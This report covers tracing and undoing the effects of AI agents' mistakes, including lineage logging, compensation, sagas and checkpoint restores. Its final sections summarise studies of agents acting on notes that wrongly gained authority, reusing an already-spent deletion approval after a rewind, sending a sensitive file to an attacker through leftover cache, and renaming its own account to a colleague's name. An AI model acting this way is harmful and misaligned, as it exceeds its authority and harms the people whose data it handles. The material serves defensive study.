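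### From the document to everything that used it

Forward tracing starts from version 7 and lists every answer and action that used it. It requires an index that maps each document version to the outputs the agent produced with that version in its prompt. The harness can build this index as it assembles prompts, by recording the run's identifier with the document's identifier, version and fingerprint.

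Suppose the wholesaler's index lists 60 runs with version 7 in the prompt between 1 and 9 June:

| What the run produced | Runs | Found by searching for citations to version 7? |
|---|---|---|
| A quote at an old price that cites version 7 | 44 | Yes |
| A quote at an old price with no citation | 9 | No |
| An order at an old price, with no message to the customer | 4 | No |
| A quote at a new price that cites version 8, also in the prompt | 3 | No, and it needs no repair |

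A search for citations would find 44 of the 57 mistakes. The index of prompts includes all 57, along with three correct quotes that someone can rule out by comparing prices. The longer list is much safer for recovery. The index also needs the dates each version was valid, because the agent was right to use version 7 in May.

Even this list can be incomplete. If the agent saved a note on 5 June that gloves cost €40, it might use the note on 20 June, when version 7 is no longer in the search index. The 20 June run would not appear under version 7. The responder has to look up which notes and summaries came from the document, then which runs used them, and repeat this until nothing new turns up. The four orders may also have led to invoices and shipments, which other business systems record.

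Shah and Kathrotia record the identifiers needed to find what else relied on a mistake, but they tested only tracing a mistake back to its source. They also cite a study of shared agent memory in which the system had to record 75% to 90% of the links between entries and their sources to prevent the leaks that researchers had measured. An index that covers only the main document store may therefore miss too many links.

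Few researchers work on this part of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to governing or recovering it. It warns that a deleted record can survive in something derived from it, as the €40 price does in the note.

### Documents that changed or won't open

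If somebody had typed the new prices into the existing file instead of creating version 8, the citation on the €40 quote would now open a page that lists gloves at €46, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had misread it. A fingerprint recorded at the time of the quote would show that the file had changed, but only a saved copy would show the old price. Hirsch and colleagues worked from saved pages to avoid paywalls and changes to web pages.

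Some cited sources exist but can't be opened by the person or program checking them. In one test by Rao and colleagues, 6.6% to 17.0% of the cited addresses, depending on the model, were blocked to automated requests, mostly at academic publishers. Nearly all the pages they rechecked with a browser were live. In a company, an agent may have read a payroll file that the investigator isn't allowed to open. The investigator can compare fingerprints to confirm which version the agent read, but somebody with access has to check whether it contained the mistake.

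### Citations for actions

An order has fields for the product, quantity and price, but no sentence to attach a citation to. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that records link sources to the arguments of each tool call, then to its output and anything that later used that output. For one of the wholesaler's four orders, the record could link the price to version 7 and the quantity to the customer's email. The responder would then know to correct the price but not the quantity.

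When such links are missing, an investigator can try to reconstruct them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a system that uses three methods to rank earlier steps as possible sources of an action, and asks a language model to choose when the rankings disagree. The system looks for the step that first introduced the information or instruction, not a later one that repeated it. According to the paper, the result doesn't establish what happened inside the acting model, so the chosen source is a lead that the responder should test with a rerun.

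### When memory drops the limits on a source

The finding Shah and Kathrotia cite, that notes gained authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, comes from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the same claim comes only from another source, such as a third party's report or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers used seven memory systems, each with seven models, to turn the conversations into notes. An AI judge checked whether the notes preserved the limits on how an agent could use the claim.

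For example, a third party's report might become the note "The user lives in Seattle", and an agent might later use that note to update the user's profile.

"48 of 49" sounds more alarming than the detailed results because it counts every combination in which at least one note gained authority. On average, 17.8% of the claims that should have stayed limited gained authority, 8.2% kept their limits, and the systems did not save the other 74.0%. The one combination without a failure had saved none of its 350 limited claims. But among the claims that the systems saved, about two-thirds lost their limits, which is a serious rate for notes that can authorize actions.

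Agents that received notes without source information took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the note's text reduced this only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label stating what the note could authorize reduced it to 5.8%, even when the text didn't mention the source. In a test of the whole process, with a model assigning the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before.

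The test treats all tool output as unable to authorize an action. A company would need a different rule for its official price list, which an agent may well read through a tool. The company should also link each note to the document version behind it, because a label alone won't help a responder find and withdraw the notes based on version 7.

### Source tracking in failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) provides broader evidence that source tracking is useful. An AI annotator read 95 failed runs and judged which control would have addressed each error most directly. It chose source tracking most often, in 20 runs, followed by fixing the task's terms at the start and checking beliefs against the environment, with 17 runs each. In most of the 20 runs, an agent had made up a fact that a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected.

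Source tracking looks weaker when the count includes every control that could have addressed the error. It applies to 36 runs, compared with 70 for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored. These figures are judgements about what would have helped, because the researchers did not rerun any of the tasks with the controls in place. A rule that every claim must have a source would not have stopped the €40 quote, because version 7 was a real document that listed that price.

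## How can an investigator find every downstream system that was affected?

Before anyone notices an agent's mistake, other programs, agents and people may use the data the agent changed, and their results can be wrong too. To find everything affected, an investigator needs to know what each later operation read and wrote. Researchers worked out the basic procedure about twenty years ago to clean up after computer break-ins.

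### The tracing rule

An operation here is any step that uses or changes data, such as an agent's tool call, a database query or a payment. Its read set contains the items it used, and its write set contains the items it created or changed. The investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Put every item that the agent wrongly wrote into the affected set.
2. Find each later operation that read an item in the set, and add everything it wrote.
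3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Let R(o) and W(o) be the sets of items that operation o reads and writes, and let A₀ be the set of items the agent wrote wrongly. Each round takes the current set Aₖ and adds W(o) for every later operation o whose R(o) shares an item with Aₖ. The procedure always ends because the set never shrinks and the log contains a finite number of items.

The word "later" in step 2 matters because a payment that used a supplier's record on Friday is unaffected if the agent corrupted the record the following Monday. An item can also become clean again. If a clerk replaces the wrong value on Tuesday with the right one from the supplier's contract, a payment that uses the record on Wednesday is unaffected too. The investigator therefore has to trace each version of a record separately.

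With a complete log, the rule finds everything the error could have influenced through recorded data, but it can't determine whether the influence did any harm. Suppose a supplier's record lists the wrong currency, and one program looked up the currency while another looked up only the phone number. If the log shows which fields each program read, the investigator can ignore the phone lookup. Otherwise, somebody has to check both programs.

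### Forty supplier records

In a hypothetical example, a company with 6,000 suppliers asks an agent to switch some of them from dollars to euros. On Monday, the agent also switches 40 suppliers that still bill in dollars. By Wednesday, the company's payment program has sent 12 payments in the wrong currency, and three spending reports include those payments.

The affected set starts with the 40 supplier records. The next round adds the 12 payments, because the payment program read the currency from those records. Another round adds the three reports, which use data from the payments. No operation has read the reports, so the trace ends with 55 items.

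That result requires a complete log, and this company's log has gaps. The agent made its changes through another vendor's connector. The connector lost contact with the supplier database while sending two of the changes, then resent them under its own identifier, so the investigator can match only 38 records to the agent. Three of the payments went to the suppliers in the two unmatched records, so the trace finds only nine payments. It finds no reports, because the reporting tool logs who ran each report but not which payments it read.

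Recall and precision measure how well a trace worked. Recall is the share of affected items that the trace found, here 47 of 55. Precision is the share of flagged items that were actually affected, here 47 of 47.

| Method | Items flagged | Affected items among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the log and its identifiers | 47 | 47 | 85% | 100% |
| Flag every change since the error | 200 | 55 | 100% | 27.5% |
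| Flag every supplier record the agent had permission to change | 6,000 | 40 | 73% | 0.7% |

If the company reversed all 200 changes its systems made in those two days, it would deal with all 55 affected items but discard 145 valid changes. Searching by permission does worse on both measures. It covers all 40 supplier records but none of the payments or reports, because other programs made those.

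The list of 200 is more useful as a list to check than as a list to reverse. The trace accounts for 47 of the items, and eight of the remaining 153 are affected. In a real incident, the investigator wouldn't know the total of 55 and so couldn't calculate the recall, but could check a random sample of the items the trace left out. A sample of 50 from the remaining 153 would contain two or three affected items on average, enough to show that the trace was incomplete.

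Gaps near the start of a chain reduce recall the most. Finding the connector's two missing changes would also reveal the three payments that depended on them, raising recall to 52 of 55, or 95%. It therefore makes sense to confirm the list of wrong writes, for example against the supplier database's own change log, before turning to reports.

### What tracing achieved after break-ins

The best evidence that tracing works better than reversing everything comes from ordinary servers. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that records which running programs read and wrote which files, and stores the log on a separate machine. An administrator starts with something suspicious, such as a strange file. Taser traces it back through the log to possible causes, and the administrator picks the real one. Taser then uses the tracing rule to work forwards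 from that cause, and undoes the affected changes while keeping the others.

The researchers staged six incidents on a server that ran a photo album site with simulated users. Some began with attacks, but in one an administrator installed a media player in the wrong directory. The researchers examined every changed file by hand to determine which changes should be undone. Undoing everything since the incident would have reverted between 633 and 1,877 legitimate changes after one day, and between 2,557 and 5,338 after a week. Taser's normal tracing policies reverted at most 11 legitimate changes and missed at most two that should have been undone.

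The difference was largest for small incidents. In one case, an intruder guessed a guest's password and uploaded pictures to the photo site, and the correct repair took 39 changes. Undoing everything after a day would have reverted 35 legitimate changes for each bad one.

These results make tracing look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the researchers tuned it on the same incidents. Many programs read a few shared files, such as the list of user accounts, so one bad entry there can cause tracing to mark nearly everything that follows as affected. Taser lets an administrator name files that tracing should not pass through. When the first runs marked too much, Goel and colleagues added files to this list and ran the trace again.

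The list can also cause a trace to miss affected files. In one incident, the intruder added an account to the shared password file and used it to log in again two days later. With that file on the list, two of the three tracing policies missed the pictures that the intruder downloaded to the server on the second visit. A supplier table is like the password file because almost every purchasing program reads it. A company can't simply exclude it from the trace, so it needs to log reads by row or field.

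Another incident shows how the definition of "read" changes the result. An intruder made a professor's grades file editable, and a student changed the grades. A second student copied the altered file and also created two unrelated files. The broadest policy tested counted even looking up a file's name as a read, and it marked all three of the second student's files. The narrowest policy ignored file reads and missed the copy. A policy that counted reading a file's contents, but not its name or permissions, marked the copy and correctly left out the two unrelated files. No policy was best in every incident, and Goel and colleagues found it useful to run several and compare the results.

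An investigator can also test a possible link in the log by running the later operation again. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that undoes an intruder's changes and then reruns the legitimate actions those changes influenced. If an action gives the same output with the corrected data, nothing that relied on its output needs repair. This works well for a payment program, which gives the same output for the same input. An agent may give different outputs for the same input, so the investigator needs the same precautions as when rerunning an agent to test a citation.

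Keeping records as complete as Retro's slows programs and takes up storage. Across the workloads tested, programs took 35% to 127% longer to run, and the logs grew by 4 to 150 gigabytes a day. A conference paper submission site, under the load of the last half hour before a deadline, was at the low end of both ranges. A company that wants to trace supplier records and payments can log far fewer events than Retro, which logs activity throughout a computer's operating system.

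### Where the chain breaks

Taser follows activity on one machine. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a later paper on the same system, reports that Taser works well for attacks that take place in a single session, but that linking separate sessions is difficult. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, by King, Mao and colleagues, extends the same kind of graph across several computers. To follow an effect from one computer to the next, an investigator must match a message in the sender's log with the same message in the receiver's. Company systems use correlation identifiers for this, but the identifiers often aren't passed all the way to the last system in the chain.

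In the supplier example, the connector had already dropped an identifier. Any of the other breaks in this table would have made the affected set larger than 55, and the agent's log would have contained no sign of it:

| Break in the chain | Example | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor drops the identifier | A connector sends a change under its own code | The receiving system's change log, matched by value and time |
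| A scheduled job uses the data | A nightly program recalculates credit limits in euros | The job's queries, and the rows they returned |
| Someone exports a copy | A buyer downloads the supplier list on Tuesday | Download logs, and a search of shared folders for the wrong values |
| A person acts on a message | A buyer reads that a supplier now bills in euros and agrees a new price by phone | The mail gateway's list of recipients, who can say what they did |
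| Another agent remembers it | A purchasing agent saves a note about the supplier's currency | The memory store, and any summaries made from the note |
| An outside party uses it | The supplier's bank converts a payment and charges a fee | The partner's own records |

Scheduled jobs are the easiest of these to fix, because a program can determine which data a database query reads by parsing its text. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) puts a parser between an agent and its database to extract the tables and columns that each query uses. The agent can't leave anything out because it doesn't have to report what it reads. The same method would work for a nightly job.

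However, the parser can fail in three cases. If a query reads a "view", which is a stored query that looks like a table, the parser records only the view's name unless it also has the view's definition. A search for operations that read the supplier table would then miss the credit-limit job if that job reads the table through a view called "active_payees". Stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside the database, can read tables that don't appear in the calling query. The parser can also fail to trace columns that a query renames several times.

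When the parser fails, Sangaraju and Vissa treat the result as if it contained every sensitive column. An investigator can similarly treat an operation with an unknown read set as possibly affected. This only helps if the log shows that the read set is unknown, and it may not, because an unexpanded view can look like an ordinary table.

Agents' memories are harder to trace, because wrong data, such as the old price of gloves, can survive in a note. In their survey, Ding and colleagues note that updating a fact rarely leads a system to re-examine the summaries, learned procedures and commitments derived from the old one. They also warn that errors can spread quickly through a memory shared by several agents, because each agent treats what it finds there as correct.

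People leave the least evidence of how they used the wrong data. The mail gateway can show who received a message but not who acted on it, and a price agreed by phone may not appear in any log. The practical way to find out is to ask the recipients, starting with those whose jobs involve the affected suppliers. The company has to tell outside parties which data was wrong and ask what they did with it.

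Some effects of an error leave no record to trace. Suppose the payment program skipped an invoice because its currency no longer matched the supplier's record. The payment is late because of the agent's mistake, but the program wrote nothing, so step 2 of the tracing rule adds nothing. Taser has the same limitation because it doesn't replay failed operations, although Goel and colleagues recognize that some might have succeeded without the intrusion. A company can reduce the problem by logging refused and skipped operations along with what they read, and by having the investigator search those entries too.

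### What an agent has read

A payment program's code determines which fields it uses, so its read set is fairly clear. An agent's read set is unclear because a language model computes each new token from the whole prompt, so anything in the prompt may have influenced the result. The safest definition is therefore that an agent has read everything in its prompt, but this marks far too much as affected.

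Suppose the company has another agent that answers suppliers' emails in one long session. For the third of 50 emails, the harness loads one of the 40 wrong records into the prompt, and the record stays there. The safe definition marks that reply and the 47 after it as affected. If only one of these 48 replies mentions the currency, the precision is 2%, and somebody has to read 47 harmless replies.

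Taser had the same problem with a web server. A single server process handles requests from many unrelated visitors, and once a process had served the intruder, Taser treated everything that process did afterwards as suspect. In the photo site incident, this raised the number of legitimate changes wrongly marked from 11 to 415 after a day and 701 after a week, under the broader policies. The number would have been higher if the server software hadn't regularly replaced its processes. Goel and colleagues' solution was to treat each visitor's connection as a separate unit.

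The equivalent for the email agent is to start each email with a fresh prompt. The wrong record would then affect only the replies for which the harness loaded it. This separation fails if the agent carries notes from one email to the next, and it isn't possible for a task that needs one long session.

Compaction makes over-marking worse because a summary mixes many sources. Shah and Kathrotia note that if a summary takes on the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. A wrong supplier record would have the same effect. Their suggestions include recording the sources for each claim in the summary and keeping tool results outside the prompt in named variables. With variables, the harness can log which results the agent used, so the read set becomes almost as clear as a payment program's.

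*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system for restricting what agents do, uses a much narrower definition. It links one tool call to a later one only if the earlier call supplied a value for one of the later call's arguments, and it labels the link with that argument. Values from the user's prompt get their own links. If a value's recorded source doesn't match any known call, the system labels the source unknown and treats it as hostile. Applied to the 50 emails, this definition would mark only the replies that contain a value from the wrong record.

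But it would miss cases where the record influenced a decision without supplying a value. Suppose the email agent reads in the wrong record that a supplier bills in euros, and therefore forwards the supplier's complaint to the Frankfurt office instead of the one in Chicago. The agent takes the office's address from a staff directory, so no argument in the call contains anything from the wrong record and no link leads back to it.

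An investigator can use both definitions, much as Goel and colleagues compared their policies. Items with an argument link should be repaired first. Items that merely shared a prompt with a wrong record go on a list to check, starting with those where an error would do the most harm, such as payments and messages to customers. I expect checking that list to be most of the work.

### How much lineage is enough

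Lineage is the recorded chain from a piece of data back to its sources and forward to whatever was made from it. Few agent designs record enough of it to trace data forward. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 153 (35%) deal with where stored information came from, 88 (20%) with auditing how an agent used it, and 27 (6%) with rolling back its effects. None of them reports how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what it cost. Much of the work on sources uses fixed logs, which lack the links a program needs to trace a wrong fact to everything derived from it.

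The counts are approximate and show which topics a work touches on, not whether its methods succeed. The survey also searched specifically for work on rollback and governance, so those topics may be even rarer in the field as a whole. But interest is growing. The share of works with some form of rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

Sangaraju and Vissa provide a rare measurement of the effects of incomplete lineage. In their simulation, agents from several departments share a store of calculated results. Some results depend on sensitive columns, such as customers' incomes, that not every department may see. The system records which columns went into each result and withholds the result from any department that lacks permission for one of them. The researchers then deleted part of this lineage and counted the leaks.

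| Share of columns recorded | Leak rate, five-table database | Leak rate, eight-table database |
|---|---|---|
| No lineage check | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| 75% | 0% | Above 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

The larger database needed more complete records because its sensitive columns were spread over more steps of each calculation. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend keeping records that are at least 90% complete.

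That target is probably too low for tracing errors. The system can block a result after finding one forbidden column, even if it misses others. An investigator needs the particular links that lead to each affected item, and the chance that one is missing grows with each step. If a log captures 90% of links at random, and each affected item has only one path back to the error, a trace finds 90% of the items one step away, 81% two steps away and 73% three steps away.

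Several systems from 2026 build the necessary graphs for agents. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts an agent's chronological log into a graph that connects each tool call to the data it used and produced. An investigator can also compare the graphs of several runs to see where they diverge. One memory system in Ding and colleagues' survey applies the tracing rule almost directly. When a source turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it and restores only the items that pass a new check. According to the survey, this cut agents' exposure to invalid memories to nearly zero, but it depends on a complete graph, and summarizing often destroys the links.

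Accuracy tests of such graphs have mostly measured tracing in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its cause. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, a log of tool calls led to the faulty step in only 16.7% of runs and an OpenTelemetry-style trace in 10.8%, while their full records led to it in nearly all runs. These figures don't measure what share of the affected systems a forward trace would find, because a graph that reliably leads back to one cause could still omit many of that cause's effects.

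A company can measure that recall on its own systems. It can create a dummy supplier with an unusual but harmless value, such as a made-up street name, and let the nightly jobs, exports and agents run for a week. It can then search every system for the street name and compare the places where it appears with those in the trace. The search won't detect results that used the value without copying it, but each copy missing from the trace reveals a link that the logs didn't record.

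## Which effects can be undone, and what must the records hold to undo them?

A trace gives the responder a list of affected items, and each item needs its own repair. In the supplier example, a log entry might show that the agent set a supplier's currency to euros on Monday. All 40 of the wrongly changed suppliers billed in dollars, so somebody could work out the old value. If the agent had overwritten 40 bank account numbers, the same kind of entry would contain only the new numbers, so the responder could not reverse the changes from the log alone and would have to find the old numbers elsewhere.

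### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if somebody can put the system back as it was. It is compensatable if a new action, called a compensation, can offset it without erasing it. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

| Class | Example | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes a supplier's currency | Write the earlier value back | Nothing, if no one used the record in between |
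| Compensatable | The agent pays an invoice twice | Ask the supplier for a refund | Extra entries on the bank statement, and perhaps a fee |
| Irreversible | The agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor | None, though the company can ask the competitor to delete it | The competitor knows the prices |

An effect can move from one class to another over time. A wrong delivery address is reversible until the warehouse ships the parcel, but after that the company has to send another parcel. A deleted Railway volume can now be restored for 48 hours, and after that only if a backup exists.

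*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that companies classify actions in this way before an agent may take them, and require explicit permission for any that cannot be compensated. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, advises placing irreversible steps after all critical checks have passed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding an agent's outgoing actions in a buffer until it had checked them. Deleting an email while it is still in the buffer completely undoes the mistake.

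### What each repair requires

| Repair | What somebody must have recorded beforehand | What an ordinary action log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reversal | The value before the change | Often the old value |
| Restore | A separate snapshot of the data | The data itself |
| Compensation | The original arguments and result, and an action that offsets them | Often the result, and usually the offsetting action |
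| Safe retry | A request key, which the receiving service also stores | Any way for the receiver to recognize a repeat |

Restoring a record's earlier value can overwrite valid later changes. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 60 on Monday, and on Tuesday a buyer negotiates 45. Restoring the 30-day terms would erase the ones the buyer negotiated. The responder should restore the earlier value only if the record still has the version number it received when the agent changed it. If the number is higher, someone has to review the later changes.

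Running totals need a different repair. Say the agent wrongly removes 20 boxes from a stock count of 100, and a customer then buys 5, leaving 75. Resetting the count to 100 would erase the sale, while adding 20 gives the correct count of 95. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, judge such a repair by comparing its result with what the later transactions would have produced without the mistaken one, which in this example is also 95.

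Compensating for a mistake doesn't always restore the state that would have existed without it. Suppose a mistake lowers an inventory count from 100 boxes to 80, and the sales program then refuses an order for 90. Adding 20 makes the count accurate again, but without the mistake the company would have sold 90 boxes and had 10 left. It has lost a sale, which it might recover only by calling the customer. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to leave the data consistent, but not necessarily as it would have been without the mistake.

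A restore needs a snapshot that the agent's credentials can't delete, and it discards every valid change made since that snapshot. When the damage is limited to a few records, a responder can avoid this loss by restoring the snapshot to a spare database and copying only those records across. Soft delete keeps recent data available without a separate snapshot, but it protects only against deletions, not overwrites.

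To take a compensating action, the responder needs the receiving service's response as well as the agent's request. For example, cancelling a flight usually requires the confirmation number, which the airline creates after the agent sends the booking request. If the log contained only the request and the word "success", the responder would have to search for the booking on the airline's website.

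### Retrying without doing it twice

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay €900 and the connection drops before the answer arrives. The harness can't tell whether the payment went through. An idempotency key is a code sent with a request so that the receiving system carries out the request only once, even if it arrives twice. If the harness resends the request with the same key, the service returns the first outcome instead of paying again.

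The service has to store the key, the charge and the result in one indivisible step. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) models a draft protocol that updates the amount spent before it returns its response. If the response is lost and the agent retries without a stable key, the protocol can count the charge twice. A corrected version stores the key, charge and result together and reuses the first result on a retry. The paper also describes a checkout protocol that requires a key on its ordinary web interface but not on its interface for agents' tools. That seems like a mistake, since agents are hardly less likely than other clients to repeat a request.

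Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the draft internet standard for these keys lets each server decide how long to keep them, but doesn't explain how a client can check that its retries fall within that period. If a payment service forgets keys after 24 hours and a harness that crashed on Friday resumes on Monday, its retry will make a second payment. A company therefore needs to compare the longest its harness could take to retry with how long each service keeps keys.

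### The saga pattern

A database transaction normally takes effect as a whole or not at all. Long transactions tie up data that other users need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that other work can run between. If the short transactions don't all succeed, compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

An online order could work like this:

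1. The shop reserves the goods and records how to release them.
2. It charges the customer's card and records how to refund the charge.
3. It tries to book a courier, and the booking fails.
4. It refunds the card.
5. It releases the goods.

A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. A successful saga runs T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the saga compensates for the completed steps in reverse order by running Cⱼ, …, C₁.

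The compensations usually run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Microsoft notes that this order isn't mandatory, and suggests starting with the data store where an inconsistency would matter most. Other users can also see a saga's changes before it finishes. Between steps 1 and 5, another customer might see that the goods are out of stock and buy them elsewhere.

Sagas respond when a step fails, but many of an agent's mistakes are steps that succeed. The supplier database accepted all 40 wrong currencies without an error. Korth and colleagues point out that a transaction can be valid to the system even though people later discover it should not have gone ahead. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop that may already have ordered replacements from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether to cancel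 the order and whether to keep the customer on the list. A company undoing an agent's purchase several days later has to make similar choices, and the log won't show which ones are right.

### Compensation for agents

A developer can write a saga in advance if the steps are known, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move the job of recovery out of the model and into a program that intercepts its tool calls. RAC works as follows:

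1. It logs each tool call with its arguments, status and result.
2. If a call fails, it retries when the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If neither works, it uses the log to reconstruct the order of the completed calls and goes through them backwards.
4. For each call it finds the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and fills in the arguments from the original call and its result.
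5. It adds a summary to the agent's prompt, so that the agent can continue with an account of what RAC has undone.

Developers can specify the pairs of tools in the agent's settings or in the tools' descriptions. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find them, as it did in most of the tests.

The researchers compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. On simulated customer service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the industry, and the plain agent in 45% to 90%. Success included declining a task without leaving side effects. On the telecom tasks, RAC fully completed 99% and SagaLLM 2%.

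Three harder tasks introduced failures that the prompt had not mentioned:

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights, and cancel the first two when the third fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

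Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the plain agent passed the permanent-failure task every time without RAC, while all four methods failed the flight task every time. Three runs per task are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. Still, cancelling two bookings is about as simple as a multi-step rollback gets, and RAC's failures there give companies good reason to test their own compensations before relying on them.

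RAC also has a serious gap for enterprise use because it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would interrupt harmless work, such as printing a line of text. But if an agent has booked a flight and emailed the customer, someone has to write to the customer as well as cancel the flight, and RAC would treat the email as harmless. A company could avoid this by labelling each tool as read-only, reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and having the rollback report list every irreversible action for a person to handle.

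### When compensation fails or does fresh harm

A compensation is another action in a live system, so it can fail too. The airline may keep part of the fare, or the cancellation service may be down. In RAC's published procedure, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, which could leave earlier steps in place. Microsoft recommends recording a compensation's progress so that it can resume after a failure, and making every step safe to repeat. If a refund step isn't safe to repeat, an interrupted refund might go out twice. Some failures still need a person, who should get an alert explaining why the compensation failed.

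A compensation can also succeed and make matters worse. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights and then can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Cancelling the flights would restore the starting position, but the customer would probably prefer another hotel and should decide. RAC would try alternatives first, but if those failed, it would roll back everything, including steps that were still useful.

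Perera and colleagues saw a much more extreme case when they ran SagaLLM on the permanent-failure task without its usual limits. It replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it stopped. The simulation wasted only time and model fees, but with real bookings, each compensation could have led to a cancellation fee or a confusing email to a customer. An automatic rollback therefore needs a limit on how many actions it may take before a person reviews it.

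Undoing one agent's work can damage another's. Suppose a purchasing agent books a lorry by mistake, and a logistics agent then assigns six customers' parcels to it. Cancelling the lorry corrects the booking but strands the parcels. Tallam suggests checking for such conflicts before a rollback but gives no detailed method. The trace should show this conflict if it includes what the logistics agent read.

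### Why a restored agent may repeat an action

Many agent frameworks let an operator rewind an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, and try again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *ACRFence* that Google warns in its agent framework's documentation that rewinding doesn't undo effects on outside systems. Worse, the agent may carry out the same action again.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. A later step crashes, so the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again but generates a different reference, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total. An ordinary program would normally resend its saved reference, but a language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences in the hardware can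 change its output even on settings meant to make it repeatable.

The researchers tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. That ten-in-ten rate applies to a design in which the model invents the reference. If the harness creates the key before the first attempt and keeps it outside the checkpoint, an identical retry is safe. The researchers also surveyed 12 frameworks and found reports of tool calls with repeated or leftover side effects in all of them.

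Requests that are nearly the same are still a problem. After a restore, the agent might send Bob $500 with a different note, or send $450. A person or program has to decide whether this is the old payment or a new one. ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would log each irreversible call and have a second model compare it with any similar call after a restore. If the two had the same meaning, ACRFence would return the recorded response to the agent without sending the call to the bank. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until somebody explicitly approved a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

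Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. In another of their tests, a manager approved the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deleted it. After a rewind, the agent again held the approval and had no memory of using it, so an employee could direct it to delete a different customer's data. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reused approval in both trials, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused it. The employee was malicious, but a restore done in good faith leaves the agent in the same position. The count of an approval's uses therefore has to be stored where a rewind can't reset it.

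### Mistakes that survive a restore

Even when a restore repeats nothing, it may bring back the cause of the mistake. In their study of 95 failed runs, which found source tracking often useful, Wang and colleagues also recorded whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The AI annotator judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

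One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have cleared its mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but its chat account would still have had the wrong name. The responder has to correct the account separately, and change the instructions or permissions before the agent tries again.

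A mistake can also remain in long-term memory if the restore covers the conversation but not the notes the agent saved from it. It can remain in the model server's cache of intermediate results if the application continues the same session after a rollback.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The agent first explored a branch of work containing text that named an attacker as the recipient of a sensitive file. The application then rejected the branch and deleted it from the transcript, and the agent had to send the file to an approved finance desk. The researchers varied the source of the text (a document, a tool or a user) and how forcefully it was worded, which gave nine cases per model.

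In the 25 cases, the agent sent the file to the attacker, but it never did so when the researchers rebuilt the cache from the approved transcript. In 7 of the 25 cases, the text merely stated a recipient rather than giving an order.

Results varied widely between the models included in the average. Two sent the file to the attacker in all nine cases, one did so in six, one did so once, and three never did. The risk exists only where an application reuses a session's cache after the rollback. Some servers reuse cached results only for text in the new request, so they are not affected. A company that can't tell which kind of server it has should start a new session after any rollback.

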